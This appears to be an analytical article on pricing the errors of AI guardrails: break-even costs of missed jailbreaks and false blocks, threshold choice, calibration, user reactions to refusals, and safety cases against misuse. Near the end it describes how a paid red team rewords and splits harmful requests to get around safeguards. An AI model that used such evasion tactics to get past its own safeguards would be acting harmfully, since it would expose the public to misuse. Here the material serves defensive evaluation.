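GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, catches 81.5% of jailbreaks in *BELLS-O*, flags 7.6% of harmless prompts, and costs $0.105 per 1,000 checks. GPT-5.2 catches 90.5%, flags 15.9%, and costs $1.049. Suppose that 0.1% of requests are harmful, a false block costs $0.05, and delay costs nothing.

A million requests then contain 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless ones. GPT-5-mini's false blocks cost 999,000 × 0.076 × $0.05 = $3,796, and we calculate the other entries the same way.

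| Option | Running cost | False blocks | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | $0 | $0 | 1,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | $105 | $3,796 | 185 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1,049 | $7,942 | 95 |
| Block everything | $0 | $49,950 | 0 |

The only missing number is the price of a miss, *M*. The *break-even price* is the value of *M* at which two options have the same expected cost. For no guardrail and GPT-5-mini,

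$$1{,}000M = 3{,}901 + 185M \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = \frac{3{,}901}{815} \approx \$4.79$$

and for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2,

$$3{,}901 + 185M = 8{,}991 + 95M \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = \frac{5{,}090}{90} \approx \$56.55$$

Below about $4.80 per miss, the company should have no guardrail. Between $4.80 and about $57, GPT-5-mini is cheapest, and above that GPT-5.2 is.

Above about $431 per miss, blocking everything becomes cheaper than using GPT-5.2. On these figures, a company that prices a miss at $1,000 and a false block at five cents should block every request, which means switching its product off. In practice, one of those prices is probably wrong. Five cents might be fair for an occasional false block, but it is far too low if the company turns away every customer.

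Most of the cost difference between the two models comes from false blocks. Before counting misses, GPT-5.2 costs $5,090 more per million requests, and only $944 of that is running cost.

Delay changes the result a lot. GPT-5-mini takes 0.95 seconds on average and GPT-5.2 takes 1.25. At $1 a minute, which corresponds to a wage of $60 an hour, a million requests' worth of waiting costs $15,833 with GPT-5-mini and $20,833 with GPT-5.2. The break-even prices become

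$$\frac{3{,}901 + 15{,}833}{815} \approx \$24 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5{,}090 + 5{,}000}{90} \approx \$112$$

These numbers illustrate the method and shouldn't be the basis for a purchase. The false-positive rates come from harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, and each rate is an average across three quite different test sets. GPT-5-mini flagged 1.1%, 4.0% and 17.6% of the harmless prompts in the three sets, and GPT-5.2 flagged 7.8%, 7.5% and 32.4%. If delay costs nothing and the detection rates stay the same, using one set at a time would put the upper break-even price at $48, $30 or $93 instead of $57.

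Ordinary traffic could move the break-even price further. GPT-5.2 flags only about 0.3% of plainly worded harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues didn't test GPT-5-mini on those, but if it did equally well, both models would wrongly block the same share of requests. Only their running costs would then differ, and the break-even price would fall to about $10.50.

Sampling error also makes the upper break-even price uncertain. The price would be about $26 if all four rates were at the ends of their 95% intervals that most favor GPT-5.2, and about $115 if they were at the opposite ends. All four are unlikely to be off in the same direction, but giving the price to two digits would still overstate its precision.

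A break-even price also compares only the options included in the calculation. If delay costs nothing, gpt-oss-120b would be cheaper than both models when a miss costs between about $53 and $66, since it catches 88.2% of jailbreaks for $0.136 per 1,000 checks. But it takes 2.46 seconds, so it loses this advantage when delay costs $1 a minute. At that delay cost, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast is cheaper than GPT-5-mini no matter how much a miss costs, because it catches slightly more attacks and the 0.29 seconds it saves are worth more than its extra false blocks cost.

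### The best threshold

The example treats each guardrail's detection and false-positive rates as fixed. If a guardrail scores each item, the company can choose the threshold, and its prices determine the best one.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to make whichever decision has the lowest expected cost for the item at hand. Suppose an item has probability *p* of being harmful. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average, because the company pays for a false block if the item turns out to be harmless. Letting it through costs *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*B* < *pM*, which rearranges to

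$$p > \frac{B}{B+M}$$

The calculation excludes the cost of running the benchmark and the resulting delay, since the company has already incurred both by the time it sees the score. It also excludes the base rate, because *p* should already reflect it.

If a miss and a false block are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, which is the usual default for a classifier. If a miss costs $20 and a false block costs $0.05, the threshold drops to 0.25%, so the company should flag anything with more than about a 1-in-400 chance of being harmful.

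Low precision looks much less alarming at these prices. The guardrail in the first section's example had a precision of only 8.7%, but 100 of its flags prevent about $174 of harm and cost about $4.60 in false blocks.

A company can apply the same test to a guardrail that answers only yes or no. Leaving aside running cost and delay, the company benefits from acting on the guardrail's flags if their precision is above the threshold. GPT-5-mini's precision in the worked example is only 1.1%, but that is more than four times the threshold if a miss costs $20.

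General models that answer 1 or 0 have no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can move them to a different operating point. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on four general models. When they replaced GPT-5.2's one-line prompt with a longer one written like a content policy, its accuracy on the input set fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. It flagged no harmless requests with either prompt, so the drop came entirely from its detection rate, which fell from about 92% to 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, gained 10 points of accuracy with the longer prompt. A company has no obvious way to predict these shifts from the prices, so it has to test a few prompts and put the resulting rates into the formula.

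### Calibration

The threshold rule works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often items are harmful. For example, about 2% of items with a score of 0.02 should be harmful. Many classifiers rank items well but give scores that are much too high or too low.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show how much this can matter with two models tested on the same data. Model A is better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B, but its scores are worse as probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (coded as 0 or 1), so lower is better. It is 0.33 for A and 0.24 for B.

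The researchers calculated each model's average loss over a full range of cost ratios, using three ways of setting the threshold:

| How the threshold is set | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, trusting the scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| From the costs, by choosing what share of items to flag | 0.188 | 0.248 |

A did worse than B when the scores were used as given, but it had the lowest loss in the table when only their order was used. A company that applied the threshold rule directly to A's scores would conclude that B was the better model, although the problem would be A's calibration.

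Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUROC tracks expected loss when the user sets the threshold by choosing what share of items to flag and every cost ratio is equally likely. The second condition does not hold for a company that knows roughly what its errors cost.

Scores can also go wrong because the base rate changes. Suppose a guardrail is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and the company uses it on traffic that is 0.1% harmful. If harmful and harmless items otherwise look the same as before, the company can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the new odds of harm:

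$$\frac{p_{\text{live}}}{1-p_{\text{live}}} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{test}}}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A score of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying by 1/999 gives odds of 0.019, so the item has about a 1.9% chance of being harmful. If a miss costs $20 and a false block costs $0.05, the company should still flag the item, because 1.9% is above the 0.25% threshold. That threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.71 on the guardrail's original scale. If the company forgot the correction and applied a threshold of 0.0025 to the original scores, it would flag nearly everything.

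When the scores are wrong in less regular ways, the company needs labeled examples to correct them. Petrides and Verbeke describe two common methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression sorts the examples by score and averages neighboring groups wherever a higher score goes with a lower rate of harm. It assumes only that the rate of harm doesn't fall as scores rise, so it can correct distortions that an S-shaped curve can't, but it generally needs more data.

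The company can also choose a threshold without using probabilities, by trying every threshold on labeled examples, adding up the cost of the errors at each one and choosing the one with the lowest total. The share of harmful examples needs to match the live base rate, or the company has to weight the examples so that it does. Harmful examples are usually scarce, so a handful of them may largely determine which threshold looks best.

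A company that trains its own guardrail can adjust the training data to account for the costs of misses and false blocks. Elkan proves a theorem on how to change the proportion of harmless examples so that an ordinary classifier makes cost-sensitive decisions. To make a threshold of 0.5 correct when a miss costs 400 times as much as a false block, the company would keep only 1 in 400 of the harmless examples. Because this discards nearly all the harmless examples, weighting the examples differently may work better. With either method, the company has to retrain the guardrail whenever those costs change.

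Moving the threshold is much easier, but it doesn't always give the best performance. According to *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, the best version of it depends on the ratio of the two error costs. A guardrail trained for overall accuracy may then do worse, even at its best threshold, than one trained for the company's own error costs.

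### Lines of equal cost

An *ROC curve* shows the choice by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. A guardrail with only one setting appears as a single point. Having no guardrail corresponds to the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero, and blocking everything corresponds to the top right, where both are 100%.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, write the expected loss from errors as the share of each class multiplied by its error rate and its cost. These are the last two terms of the formula for *E*. All the points with the same loss lie on a straight line with slope

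$$\frac{(1-\pi)B}{\pi M}$$

The slope is the number of points of detection the company needs in return for one more point of false positives. Lines nearer the top left have lower costs, so the best option is on the line nearest the top left.

In the worked example, the slope is 49.95 divided by the price of a miss. At $20 per miss, the slope is about 2.5, so the company should accept another point of false positives only if it gains at least 2.5 points of detection. Moving from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 adds 9.0 points of detection and 8.3 points of false positives. That ratio of 1.08 is below 2.5, so GPT-5-mini remains the better choice.

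The two models have the same expected cost from errors when the slope is 1.08, which corresponds to about $46 per miss. The earlier break-even price was $57 because it also included GPT-5.2's higher running cost. An ROC curve doesn't show running cost or delay, so a company has to add both afterwards.

Joining the best points with straight lines produces the *convex hull*, the upper edge of everything on the graph. Only options on the hull can have the lowest error cost, whatever the prices and base rate. GPT-5.4 falls just below the hull. It catches 86.4% of jailbreaks and flags 12.5% of harmless prompts, and no other system in the jailbreak test matches it on both rates, so it is on the Pareto frontier for these two measures. But the line from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 passes slightly above it, at 86.8% detection for the same false-positive rate, so one of those two always has a lower error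 cost. The gap is only 0.4 percentage points, much less than the uncertainty in GPT-5.4's detection rate, so it is a poor reason to reject GPT-5.4.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a second kind of graph, with cost on the vertical axis, on which each point of the ROC curve becomes a straight line. The expressions 3,901 + 185*M* and 8,991 + 95*M* are two such lines. At each value of *M*, the company chooses the option whose line is lowest, and the break-even prices are where a different line becomes the lowest.

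### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face much the same choice when they decide whom to treat or test further. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the *threshold probability*, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold reflects how the patient weighs missing the disease against treating it unnecessarily. Someone who would have a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

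For a guardrail, the threshold probability is the same *B*/(*B* + *M*) as before, and *net benefit* is

$$\pi D - (1-\pi)F\,\frac{B}{M}$$

The formula takes the share of all requests that are harmful and caught, then subtracts the false blocks after converting them into an equivalent number of misses.

At $20 per miss, GPT-5-mini in the worked example catches 815 harmful requests per million, and its 75,924 false blocks cost as much as missing 190, so its net benefit is 625. The net benefit is 508 for GPT-5.2, zero for having no guardrail, and about −1,500 for blocking everything. At $20 each, GPT-5-mini's 625 is a saving of about $12,500 per million requests before its running cost.

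When running cost and delay are zero, net benefit therefore ranks the options in the same order as expected cost. Its advantage is that it needs only the ratio of the two prices. A company that can't put a dollar figure on a miss may still know that it would accept 400 false blocks to prevent one. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls this ratio an exchange rate, and recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable rates because the right one is a matter of judgment. The weakness for guardrails is that delay is measured in seconds and running cost in dollars, so including them requires the dollar prices again.

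### Pricing errors, delay and missing answers

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, apply the same idea to language models in general. For each query, they add up what the system costs the company, which in the notation used above is

$$c + \lambda L + e\,P_{\text{error}} + a\,P_{\text{abstention}}$$

The value of *e* is 1 if the system makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The value of *a* is 1 if the system gives no answer, which Zellinger and Thomson call an abstention, and 0 if it gives one. Each *P* is a price. The price of error, for example, is the amount of cash that would exactly compensate the company for an error. The best system is the one with the lowest average total.

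With small changes, this scheme also covers a guardrail's errors, counting a miss as an error and a false block as a missing answer to a legitimate user. Zellinger and Thomson also give a general version that allows any number of measures, each with its own price, so a company could add a term for privacy or human review.

They reject a simpler measure, the cost-of-pass, which divides a model's cost by its accuracy. The reasoning is that a model with 50% accuracy needs two attempts on average to get a right answer. But a model that gets a particular question wrong may keep getting it wrong on every attempt. Dividing a guardrail's cost by its detection rate would have the same flaw, because a repeated check may well miss the same attack. Such a ratio also treats an error as equally costly in every business.

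Companies often set limits instead of prices. For example, they might minimize running cost while keeping the false-positive rate below 10%. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under certain regularity conditions, every set of limits corresponds to a set of prices and vice versa, so varying the prices traces out the whole Pareto frontier. A company that sets a limit is therefore implicitly setting a price. In the worked example with free delay, a 10% limit on false positives rules out GPT-5.2, so a company that keeps to that limit is acting as if a miss costs less than $57.

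The conditions can fail when there are only a few options. Some may lie on the Pareto frontier but inside the convex hull, like GPT-5.4 in the jailbreak test, and then no prices would make them the best choice. Zellinger and Thomson don't consider this a serious problem, because a company can split queries at random between two systems and get any average of their results. Sending 59% of requests to GPT-5.2 and the rest to GPT-5-mini would match GPT-5.4's false-positive rate and catch slightly more attacks. This argument is weaker for guardrails than for ordinary questions, because an attacker can resend a request until it reaches the guardrail that misses it.

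In a 2025 study, Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These made far fewer errors, but they cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long. When delay was assigned no cost, reasoning models became the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, according to the abstract and conclusion, or $0.20, according to the results section. Both thresholds are very low. An error that takes someone five minutes to fix costs more than $0.20 at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

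Delay raised the break-even price of an error considerably. When a minute of waiting cost up to $5, reasoning models were generally better if an error cost more than $10. When a minute cost $10, the threshold was $100 in the paper's results section but $10 in its introduction. These are 2025 results for models such as o3, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, and both prices and models have changed since, so the method is now more useful than the numbers.

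Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors cost so much more than computing. That advice is harder to apply to guardrails. In their test, any question could lead to an expensive error, so better accuracy could save money on every one. A guardrail on traffic that is 0.1% harmful checks 1,000 requests for each one it needs to catch. GPT-5.2 costs less than a tenth of a cent more per check than GPT-5-mini, but that comes to about $10.50 for each extra attack it catches. It also blocks twice as many harmless requests, and assigning a higher cost to errors makes those mistaken blocks more expensive too.

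### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Companies rarely know their prices exactly. Zellinger and Thomson suggest working out the best option over a range of prices, because the same option is often best across much of the range. If a company has to choose before it learns the true price of a miss, it only needs the average of the possible prices, because expected cost rises linearly with that price. A company that thinks a miss is equally likely to cost $10 or $70 should choose as if it costs $40.

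Each row of the table shows, for the worked example, how much a miss must cost before each option becomes the cheapest of the four. If a miss costs less than the GPT-5-mini figure, the company is better off with no guardrail.

| False block | Delay | Base rate | GPT-5-mini above | GPT-5.2 above | Block everything above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | Free | 0.01% | $48 | $566 | $4,315 |
| $0.05 | Free | 0.1% | $4.79 | $57 | $431 |
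| $0.05 | Free | 1% | $0.47 | $5.61 | $43 |
| $0.05 | Free | 10% | $0.04 | $0.52 | $3.87 |
| $0.05 | $1 a minute | 0.01% | $242 | $1,122 | $2,122 |
| $0.05 | $1 a minute | 0.1% | $24 | $112 | $212 |
| $0.05 | $1 a minute | 1% | $2.42 | $11 | $21 |
| $0.05 | $1 a minute | 10% | $0.24 | $1.08 | $1.68 |
| $1.00 | Free | 0.01% | $934 | $9,326 | $88,407 |
| $1.00 | Free | 0.1% | $93 | $932 | $8,833 |
| $1.00 | Free | 1% | $9.24 | $92 | $875 |
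| $1.00 | Free | 10% | $0.84 | $8.40 | $80 |

The best choice depends heavily on the base rate. If harmful requests are ten times rarer, the break-even prices rise about tenfold, because the company pays almost as much for checks and false blocks but has a tenth as many attacks to stop. For a company that prices a miss at $20 and a false block at $0.05, and assigns no cost to delay, the cheapest option is no guardrail at a base rate of 0.01%, GPT-5-mini at 0.1%, GPT-5.2 at 1%, and blocking everything at 10%. A company that has never measured its base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error that large matters more here than the difference between the two models.

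The price of a false block matters nearly as much. Raising it from $0.05 to $1 makes the GPT-5-mini figures about 19 times higher and the GPT-5.2 figures about 16 times higher. At $1 per false block, before counting misses, running cost is about 1% of the cost difference between the two models, so a discount on either model would hardly change the choice.

Delay matters most when false blocks are cheap. With a $1 false block and a base rate of 0.1%, pricing delay at $1 a minute raises the break-even prices only from $93 to $113 and from $932 to $987. With a $0.05 false block, the same charge for delay makes the lower break-even price five times as high. If a false block cost $0.01, neither guardrail would be worth using at any price of a miss, because 0.95 seconds of waiting would cost $0.016, more than refusing the request. Few users would rather be refused than wait a second, so a company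 that gets this result should check its prices before it gives up on guardrails.

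## Putting a price on missed attacks and wrongly blocked users

Break-even prices let a company put off estimating what its errors cost, but it still has to decide whether a missed attack costs more or less than, say, $57. To decide, it needs one estimate for the cost of a missed attack and another for the cost of wrongly blocking a user, and either could easily be several times too high or too low.

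### From a miss to a loss

A miss can lead to several kinds of loss, such as a lawsuit, a fine or a canceled contract. For each kind, the company multiplies the size of the loss by the chance that one miss leads to it, then adds up the results.

The chance is usually harder to estimate than the size, because several things have to happen between the miss and the loss. The model has to answer the request, someone has to do harm with the answer, and someone has to trace the harm back to the company. Suppose a company guesses that its model answers 20% of the harmful requests that get past the guardrail, that 1 in 1,000 of those answers leads to harm, that victims trace 1 in 10 of those harms back to the company, and that each such case costs $500,000. The price of a miss is then

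$$0.2 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 \times \$500{,}000 = \$10$$

Each of the three chances could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the price could be as low as $0.37 or as high as $270. In the earlier comparison of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, assuming delay costs nothing, the best choice would be no guardrail at the low price and GPT-5.2 at the high price.

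The best guess is also lower than the average. If each chance is equally likely to be a third of the guess or three times the guess, the average price is $46, because the high combinations raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. Expected cost depends on the average, so a company that enters the best guess of $10 underprices missed attacks.

Some companies can skip the chain of guesses by dividing their past losses by their past misses. If about 10,000 harmful requests got through in a year and led to two incidents costing $40,000 each, the price is $8 per miss. A year without incidents doesn't mean the price is zero. If each miss had a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, a company with 10,000 misses a year would still have no incidents in about 5% of years. At $40,000 per incident, the price would then be $12 per miss.

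### The malpractice calculation

Zellinger and Thomson work through an example for medical diagnosis, using data on lawsuits against doctors:

$$\text{price of error} = \text{cost of a lawsuit} \times \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{lawsuit}) \times P(\text{lawsuit})}{P(\text{error})}$$

The fraction is Bayes' theorem, and it gives the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit. The inputs are:

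- A lawsuit costs $500,000, rounded up from an average payout of $485,348.
- Two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine medical error.
- One diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of facing a claim each year, which means one claim every 13.5 years, and at three diagnoses an hour makes about 100,000 in that time.
- One diagnosis in 100 is wrong. This starts from an estimate that 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year, and allows for people who receive several diagnoses.

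On these figures, 1 error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so an error costs about $333. The same passage first puts the cost at about $1,000, a threefold difference that suggests the method gives only rough estimates.

The error rate is the weakest input. If 5% of diagnoses are wrong, the price per error falls to $67, and if 0.1% are wrong, it rises to $3,333, because the same number of lawsuits is spread over more or fewer errors.

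Other assumptions make the price too high. The 7.4% covers malpractice claims of every kind, including those about surgery, and many claims end without a payout. If half the claims concerned diagnosis and a quarter of those led to a payout, the price would be about $42. But the calculation leaves out legal fees, staff time and patients who go elsewhere, all of which would raise the price. A hospital could reasonably use any figure from tens of dollars to a few thousand, so it should check whether its choice of system changes within that range.

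### A chatbot error that went to a tribunal

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

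The award leaves out the work of the employee who represented the airline, the months of emails beforehand and any business lost to bad publicity. It also doesn't show how often such an error leads to a claim. If the chatbot had given 100 customers the same advice and only Moffatt had filed a claim, the award would come to about $8 per error.

The case is only an indirect guide to the cost of a missed attack, because the chatbot gave wrong advice about a fare. A guardrail that looks for harmful content would not have blocked that advice.

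### Counting the cost of a false block

A customer whose request is wrongly blocked may rephrase it, give up on it, contact support or stop using the product. Suppose a shop's assistant blocks 100 harmless requests from different customers, and that their time is worth $1 a minute:

| What the customer does | Customers | Cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases for 20 seconds and succeeds | 80 | $0.33 | $27 |
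| Gives up on the purchase | 15 | $2 | $30 |
| Contacts support | 4 | $5 | $20 |
| Leaves for good | 1 | $100 | $100 |

The total is $177, or $1.77 per false block. A company that counted only lost purchases would get $0.30. More than half the total comes from the one customer who leaves, and the share of customers who leave because of a block is the hardest of these figures to measure.

### How people react to refusals

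Most of the research concerns refusals by the model itself, which can look much like a guardrail's block to a user. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to recognize refusals and applied it to almost 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, which is below half because many votes were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, and refusals for technical reasons, such as a lack of current data, won 16%. When the other answer was an ordinary one, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%.

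Users were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. Their votes cover both justified and mistaken refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of wrongly blocking a user. Users also give up nothing by voting, and someone who votes against a refusal may keep using the model.

Users are more likely to leave after a refusal if a competitor will answer. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) fitted a model of user choice to votes from the website LMArena and found that strict moderation by proprietary models allows weaker open models to compete for risky requests. The study estimated what people would choose and did not observe customers switching, but it suggests that the cost of wrongly blocking a user depends partly on which other models are available.

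How a company words its refusals also matters. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A company that shows a fixed message after every flag could therefore reduce the harm of a false block by giving partial answers instead, without changing its guardrail, provided that those answers are safe.

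Explaining a refusal seems to help only when refusals are infrequent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each on a scale from 1 to 5. When two of the 18 were refusals, giving a reason raised the average rating of a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The reasons given were that information was missing or conflicting, so people might react differently to a safety block.

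### Measuring whether users continue

Ratings don't measure whether users leave. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured whether users sent another message after the model refused their first one. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway.

The method relies on randomness in how models generate text, which can lead the same model to refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one, much as if someone had run an experiment. Kireyev used a language model to label whether each first reply was a refusal, then recorded the prompt's content and a score for how risky it was. He used this information in a statistical model to compare refused conversations with similar ones that got an answer.

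The data came from public logs of 15 models, and the estimates were precise enough for 13 combinations of model and traffic. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

Users of Koala-13B, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference fell to 3 points after accounting for the prompt, and that could be chance. When a vendor claims that blocked customers leave more often, a company should ask whether the vendor compared customers who had made similar requests.

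The effect of a refusal also varies with the users. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was a drop of 7.6 points on one sample of traffic and 2.9 points on another that contained more risky prompts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was an increase of 8.2 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages that followed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request, so another message doesn't always mean that the user is satisfied.

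These results are the best evidence here on what users do after a refusal, but the models are old, many of the users were enthusiasts or testers, and every prompt analyzed showed some sign of risk. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affected both the refusal and the user's decision to continue.

More importantly for the price, sending another message doesn't mean a customer will stay, and none of these studies measures canceled accounts. If another message is worth 10 cents to the company, a drop of 7.6 points costs it less than a cent, while losing the $100 customer in the shop example would cost far more.

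A company can run Kireyev's method on its own logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, plus a little computing. The method works poorly when refusals are predictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answered ones for a reliable comparison. A guardrail that always gives the same verdict on the same text has a similar problem. If the guardrail produces scores, the company could compare customers whose requests scored just above the threshold with those just below, and follow them long enough to see who cancels.

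### Human review

The cost of human review is the number of flags multiplied by the time per case and the reviewer's wage. Zellinger and Thomson use a wage of $60 an hour to illustrate the price of latency. At that wage, a two-minute review costs $2. The table shows the total review cost for a million requests if the guardrail has a 95% detection rate.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision | Review bill | Cost per harmful request caught |
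|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% | $20,188 | $213 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% | $21,880 | $23 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% | $3,898 | $4.10 |
| 1% | 1% | 19,400 | 49% | $38,800 | $4.08 |

The cost per catch is the cost of one review divided by the precision. The reviews in the second row take about 365 hours, so a service with a million requests a day would need around 46 people reviewing for eight hours every day.

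Review can save money by releasing harmless requests, but only if false blocks are expensive. With a precision of 8.7%, a $2 review pays for itself this way only when a false block costs more than about $2.19. A false block costs the shop in the example $1.77, so leaving those customers blocked is cheaper than reviewing the flags. The true break-even cost is higher than $2.19, because reviewers make mistakes and customers may leave while they wait. A company that only wants to know its precision can review a random sample of flags for much less than reviewing them all.

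### Where pricing breaks down

Expected loss works best for errors that are frequent and fairly small, because a company can soon check its guesses against its own records, which it can't do for rare catastrophes. Suppose a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage. If one missed request in a billion leads to an attack, the price of a miss is $10. If one in a million does, the price is $10,000. No company has data that could distinguish these two chances, yet the decision depends on them. In the earlier worked example with free delay, using GPT-5-mini has the lowest expected loss at $10, while blocking every request has the lowest at $10,000.

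A company also can't lose more than it has. If an attack does $10 billion in damage and the company is worth $50 million, its owners lose at most $50 million and other people bear the rest. A price based only on the owners' losses is therefore at least 200 times too low.

A price based on legal exposure also leaves out smaller harms. In the malpractice calculation, 1,499 of every 1,500 diagnostic errors never lead to a lawsuit, so they add nothing to the $333 price, even though some of them injure patients. A company can choose to include all the harm in its price, but it may have little commercial reason to unless the law makes it pay.

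Some legal duties also don't allow a company to weigh compliance against its cost. In the Air Canada case, the airline had to take reasonable care, a standard that can take the cost of a precaution into account. But a company subject to a ban on distributing child sexual abuse material can't lawfully let some of it through to save the cost of a better filter.

### Setting a maximum risk

A company can decide how much risk is acceptable, instead of pricing each miss, and choose the cheapest option that stays below that level. It can show that the risk is low enough with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and aims for safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

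*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths or dollars lost per year. The safeguards include refusal training, guardrails on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans.

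The evidence comes from a *red team*, people the developer pays to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm. Red-team members can reword the requests, split them up and try them in any order. The developer grades each answer by how helpful it is compared with what the assistant would say without safeguards. The result is a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled over time. The developer doesn't ban accounts during the test, but it adds the delay each ban would have caused, which it estimates by having a separate team try to get around the identity checks.

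The next step turns time into risk. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, and getting around the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days, then

$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Safeguards don't stop the attacker from making progress in this model, but they slow it down, so more attackers give up before they succeed. The expected harm per year is

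$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates *R* once with the assistant and once without it, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success does $100 million of damage, 80% of attackers stop after 30 days, and the rest stop after 120. Suppose also that for each day's worth of requests, an attacker spends two more days getting around the safeguards. An attacker then makes only as much progress in 30 days as in 10 days without safeguards, and only as much in 120 days as in 40.

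| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 120 days | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1.0% | $2.8 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1.0% | 6.0% | $20.0 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 1.5% | $3.8 million |

The assistant adds $1 million of expected harm a year with safeguards and $17.2 million without them. If the limit is $2 million, the developer can release it with the safeguards.

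The red team keeps working after release, because many more people will be looking for weaknesses and may share what they find. If the estimate is on course to pass the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline by simulating a jailbreak that suddenly appears and works on every request. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their attacks. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and it would be too long for an attack that takes only a few days.

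### How far to trust the risk estimate

The red team measures only how long it takes to get around the safeguards, so experts still have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers will persist. If attackers made 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the assistant in the example would add $3 million of harm and fail the test. A fixed limit therefore still depends on the guesswork that makes the price of a miss so uncertain for rare disasters.

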